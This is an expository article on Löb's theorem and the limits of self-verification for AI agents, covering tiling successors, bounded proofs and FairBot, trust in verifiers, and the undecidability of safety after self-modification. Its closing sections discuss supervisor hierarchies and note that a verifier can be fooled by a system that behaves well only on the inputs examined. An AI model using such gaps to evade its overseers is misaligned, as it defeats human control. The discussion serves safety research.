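Diagonal arguments use a program that calls its own verifier, which most software has no reason to do. But an AI system may need to check its own code, a copy of itself, or a system it is building as its replacement. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the general problem of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent's models have to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as just another part of it. Löb's theorem sets the main limit on what a reasoner can prove about its own proofs.

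### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts a theory T accepts that if T proves a sentence p, then p is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T has mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic, it can prove this about itself only for sentences it already proves. That is, if T proves "if T proves p, then p", then T proves p.

The second incompleteness theorem gives a short proof. Suppose T proves "if T proves p, then p", and let U be T with "not p" added as an axiom.

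1. U proves that p is false, so it also proves that T does not prove p.
2. U is inconsistent exactly if T proves p. This fact is elementary enough for U to prove it. So U proves its own consistency.
3. By the second theorem, U is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves p.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time, as an example. If T could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if the hypothesis has a proof in T, then it is true", T could already prove the hypothesis itself.

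Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether T proves a sentence H that is true exactly if T proves it. Gödel's sentence is true exactly if T does not prove it, and a consistent T never proves it. The answer for H is less obvious, but it follows from Löb's theorem. T proves "if T proves H, then H", because that is half of the definition of H, so T also proves H.

### An agent that builds its successor

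In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that Löb's theorem creates a problem for an AI that tries to improve itself. They consider agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it designs a faster successor that follows the same rule. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The agent can prove from the successor's program text that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the agent also needs to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent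 would have to find those safety proofs itself, which would leave it little reason to build a successor. It can't have one general proof for all actions either, because T would then prove every action safe, even harmful ones.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. If an action's safety means that some harmful event never happens, then ZFC with the axiom "ZFC is consistent" proves that every safety claim provable in ZFC is true, by the same argument as for the controller that relies on ZFC proofs. So an agent that starts with ten such axioms, each asserting the consistency of the theory before it, can approve a successor with nine, and so on. The tenth successor uses ZFC alone, and its own successor has to use a still weaker theory. Each successor can prove less than its predecessor, even if it is faster.

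The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it for the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in game theory and computer science. These logics assume that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows them, and knows every theorem of the logic. If the agent can also form sentences that refer to its own knowledge, Löb's theorem follows. The usual logics of knowledge also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent then knows "if I know p, then p" for every p, so by Löb's theorem it knows every p, including contradictions. The paper proposes two modified logics that avoid this.

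### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give the successor less power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting it prove theorems but not act. The first agent can then check each proof it receives, so it doesn't have to trust the successor. For an agent that rewrites its own code, the equivalent is to protect part of the code from changes. The drawback is that the original agent, or the protected code, still has to approve every action. The same paper reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents that act independently. In both, each agent can justify activating the next, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a level fixed at the start.

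Another solution is to change what the agent has to prove. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests proving that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of proving safety directly. The agent then only has to show that its successor will act only with a safety proof in T and will build only successors that follow the same rule. Both facts follow from the successor's program text. Anyone who trusts T's proofs can conclude that the whole line of agents is safe, although no agent in the line can prove it. The rule also commits every descendant to T, so none can adopt better axioms.

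Both solutions leave open how an agent can judge a successor that is cleverer than itself. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself, even if they are far more intelligent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds cleverer than one's own. An agent that could predict each of its successor's decisions would not need the successor, so an agent that does need one has to rely on general facts about how the successor decides.

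People rely on such facts without proof because they judge them probable. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays out if the sentence is true, and sets the prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If T is consistent, the price on day n of "T has no contradiction of at most n symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if the limit of n symbols is replaced by any computable function of n, however fast it grows, so the method eventually assigns high probabilities to statements whose proofs in T would be far too long to write out. It also comes to treat its own later prices as reliable. Roughly, given that a sentence's future price will be at least 0.9, its price today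 would be about 0.9 or more. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected benefit has no wish to modify itself. In the simplest case, the agent chooses one plan for every situation it might face. If the world rewards only its outward behaviour, the agent has no reason to modify itself, because it can do just as well by planning to behave as the modified version would. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation determines all of the agent's behaviour and no version of the agent has to trust another.

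An agent that makes each decision separately does have to trust its other decisions, and this can go wrong. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now. It would therefore gain by modifying itself to always press green. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to modify itself if such cases never arise, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and present their theorems as sketches. The theorems also concern whether an agent would keep its design, which is desirable only if the design is safe.

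### Proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, while a physical agent can read only proofs that fit in its memory. Critch showed that limiting proof length does not by itself remove the theorem's effect. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose T proves, in one proof covering every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

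The proof uses a function g that grows more slowly than f but faster than log k. It then constructs a sentence L(k) that is equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)."

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof that short. T can prove that this proof exists, and combining that with L(k) gives a proof of p(k). For large k, all of this takes fewer than f(k) symbols.
2. By assumption, p(k) is then true. So T has proved that if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is L(k) itself.
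3. The proof of L(k) so far is a single proof for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as k has digits, so for large k the result is shorter than g(k). L(k) therefore has a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

Critch uses the theorem to determine what happens when two programs try to verify each other. The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can read the other's source code before choosing. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

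```
FairBot_k(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
            opponent cooperates with FairBot_k:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Each seems to need a proof about the other first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. To see why the programs cooperate, let p(k) be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. T can prove this for all k at once, so by the theorem it proves p(k) for every large k.

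The programs can have different code. Earlier designs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so an extra comment in the other program's code could make them defect. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided that they search for long enough proofs. As long as T is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

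Critch's argument assumes that T can confirm a proof of a given length with another that isn't much longer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the theorem for a specific proof system with a weaker bound that lets the confirming proof be polynomially longer, and formalises its framework in Lean. The theorem guarantees that a threshold for k exists but doesn't give its value.

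An agent that wants to trust its successor cannot rely on a single general proof that, for every k, T's proofs of up to k symbols are reliable, because the bounded theorem rules one out. But an agent with fixed memory needs a proof for only one limit, n. The argument Pudlák used to show that ZFC has polynomial-length proofs of Con_ZFC(n) also gives ZFC a proof, of length polynomial in n, that whatever ZFC proves in at most n symbols is true. If the polynomial were n², an agent that can handle proofs of 10¹² symbols could vouch for a successor's proofs of up to a million symbols, and that successor could vouch for proofs of up to a thousand. So a finite agent can trust a successor that uses the same axioms, but the permitted proofs get shorter with each generation unless the agents acquire more memory or accept a further axiom.

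### A system that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan consider people who use an AI system as a verifier and trust it. Their main theorem is that a system can't be accurate, trusted and capable of "human-level reasoning" all at once. They define the three terms as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
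- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can give a provably correct solution.

A system's accuracy does not depend on whether people trust it. Trust is an assumption people make about the system, and they can trust one that makes mistakes or lack enough evidence to trust one that is accurate.

The proof asks the system A whether a program always stops:

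```
Gödel_program():
    if A(Gödel_program) is "always stops":
        loop for ever
    else:
        return 0
```

Suppose first that A always finishes. Like `contrary_T`, the program does the opposite of what A answers, so an accurate A never answers "always stops", and the program therefore always stops. People who trust A can follow this argument to its conclusion, but A can't give that answer.

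Panigrahy and Sharan also cover systems that are random or may never finish. Instead of running such a system, A, their full program takes as input another program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the answer "always stops", the program runs P on the same input and returns P's result with "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0. Checking a record always finishes, and if A is accurate, the program runs P only when P always stops, so the full program always stops too. But an accurate A can never give that answer about the full program. If it did, someone could give the program its own text and the record of that answer, and the program's result would have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

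The people's proof depends on the premise that A is accurate. Without it, they have proved only that the program always stops if A is accurate, and A can prove that as well. But A can't assume its own accuracy and then announce that the program always stops, because the announcement would make A wrong. The people's only advantage over A is that they can use this premise, and if it is false, their proof doesn't establish anything.

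The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, because a system that fails on a single problem about itself doesn't meet it. People would fail a similar test. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it always stops. It loops forever if she says yes within a day, and otherwise stops. If Alice never makes a mistake, she can't say yes, but anyone who trusts her knows that the program stops. By this standard, Alice reasons below the level of friends who trust her. A second AI that trusts A could likewise solve A's problem. The theorem therefore compares a reasoner with those who trust it, and doesn't imply that people are more capable than AI.

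Reasoning with probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. Panigrahy and Sharan call a randomised verifier calibrated if, for every program on which it doesn't always abstain, its probability of answering "halts" is within 0.25 of the program's probability of halting, and similarly for "does not halt". For every calibrated verifier that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which the verifier always abstains. A similar result holds for harm, as long as the verifier does no harm while it runs. Finite running time doesn't help, as `contrary_T` shows, unless the verifier has about as much time as the program it checks.

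The theorem resembles an argument by J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that people can see the truth of Gödel's sentences and therefore have mathematical insight that no machine has. The main objection, which Panigrahy and Sharan trace to Turing, is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. To see that a theory's Gödel sentence is true, one has to know that the theory is consistent, and a machine with that premise can draw the same conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the objection by making the premise part of the theorem. This makes their result weaker, because it allows an accurate machine to match people in everything they can prove without assuming that the machine is accurate.

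### Safety after self-modification

A self-modifying system may be safe today and unsafe after its next update. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in advance, for every program, whether an update will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof treats self-modification as an update rule, a computable function that turns any program into its next version. The next version's behaviour must depend only on what the old program computes, not on how its text is written. The rule must also make at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never stops on any input must be unsafe both before and after the update. Under these conditions, keeping the same safety status is a nontrivial behavioural property, so Rice's theorem applies.

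Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example of an update rule, "safe" means that the program stops on every input, and the update keeps the program's answer for the input 0 but makes it run forever on all others. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so if we know a program is safe now, we also know its next version won't be. The undecidable question is whether the program is safe to begin with.

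The inference does hold for some other update rules. Suppose the new version runs forever on input n if the old one answers 1 to n or any smaller input, and otherwise gives the same answer as the old one. Take a program that, on input n, runs a Turing machine for n steps and answers 1 if the machine has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. This program is safe because it always stops. Its next version is safe if and only if the Turing machine never stops. So for this rule, no procedure can decide for every safe program whether it will stay safe.

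Like Rice's theorem, the result covers arbitrary programs, but a developer can choose which programs and updates to allow. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The procedure `run_guest`, which cuts off any program after a million steps, is a counterexample. If each new version runs inside it, the versions can keep changing forever, and a single short proof shows that all of them stop. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem, though it reduces the capacity for self-improvement. The theorem doesn't apply to hardware with fixed memory, though searching the machine's states would usually take far too long.

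In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every modification should come with a proof. This makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even though it can rewrite itself. If the first version is safe, and a fixed checker accepts a new version only with a proof that it is safe and leaves the checker in place, then every version is safe. Löb's theorem still matters because this conclusion relies on the checker's theory not proving falsehoods, which that theory can't establish. The developers have to assume it, as they do whenever they accept a formal proof, but the system can follow the rule without proving it. The system will reject some good modifications because nobody can find a proof, and it has to wait while the checker works.

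Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any verifier can be fooled by a system that behaves well on every input the verifier examines and badly on all others. Like Agarwal's example of the hidden threshold, this is a limit on testing and doesn't affect a verifier that reads the program's text.

### Supervisors for supervisors

Developers might use a second AI to supervise the first, a third to supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces a guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the system it supervises will miss some violations, so each supervisor must be at least as capable, and must therefore be a general, self-modifying AI. The theorem on updates implies that no algorithm can certify that such an AI will keep supervising correctly. However many supervisors developers add, the one at the top remains uncertified.

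The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself and that its update rule can turn a correct supervisor into a faulty one. Supervision requires neither, and the theorem doesn't apply to a supervisor that never changes. Such a supervisor can also be less capable than the system it supervises, if that system has to supply a proof. The chain of supervisors can then end with a small, fixed proof checker, as Yampolskiy's regress of checkers can.

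This works only for properties that somebody has specified formally and that the supervised system can prove. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is also aimed at scalable oversight, in which weaker or comparable systems help people supervise stronger ones. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. In scalable oversight, the supervisor often has to judge properties that nobody has specified formally, such as whether a piece of advice is honest. A supervisor that sees only a sample of the system's behaviour can miss violations outside that sample, and so can a second supervisor that sees the same sample.
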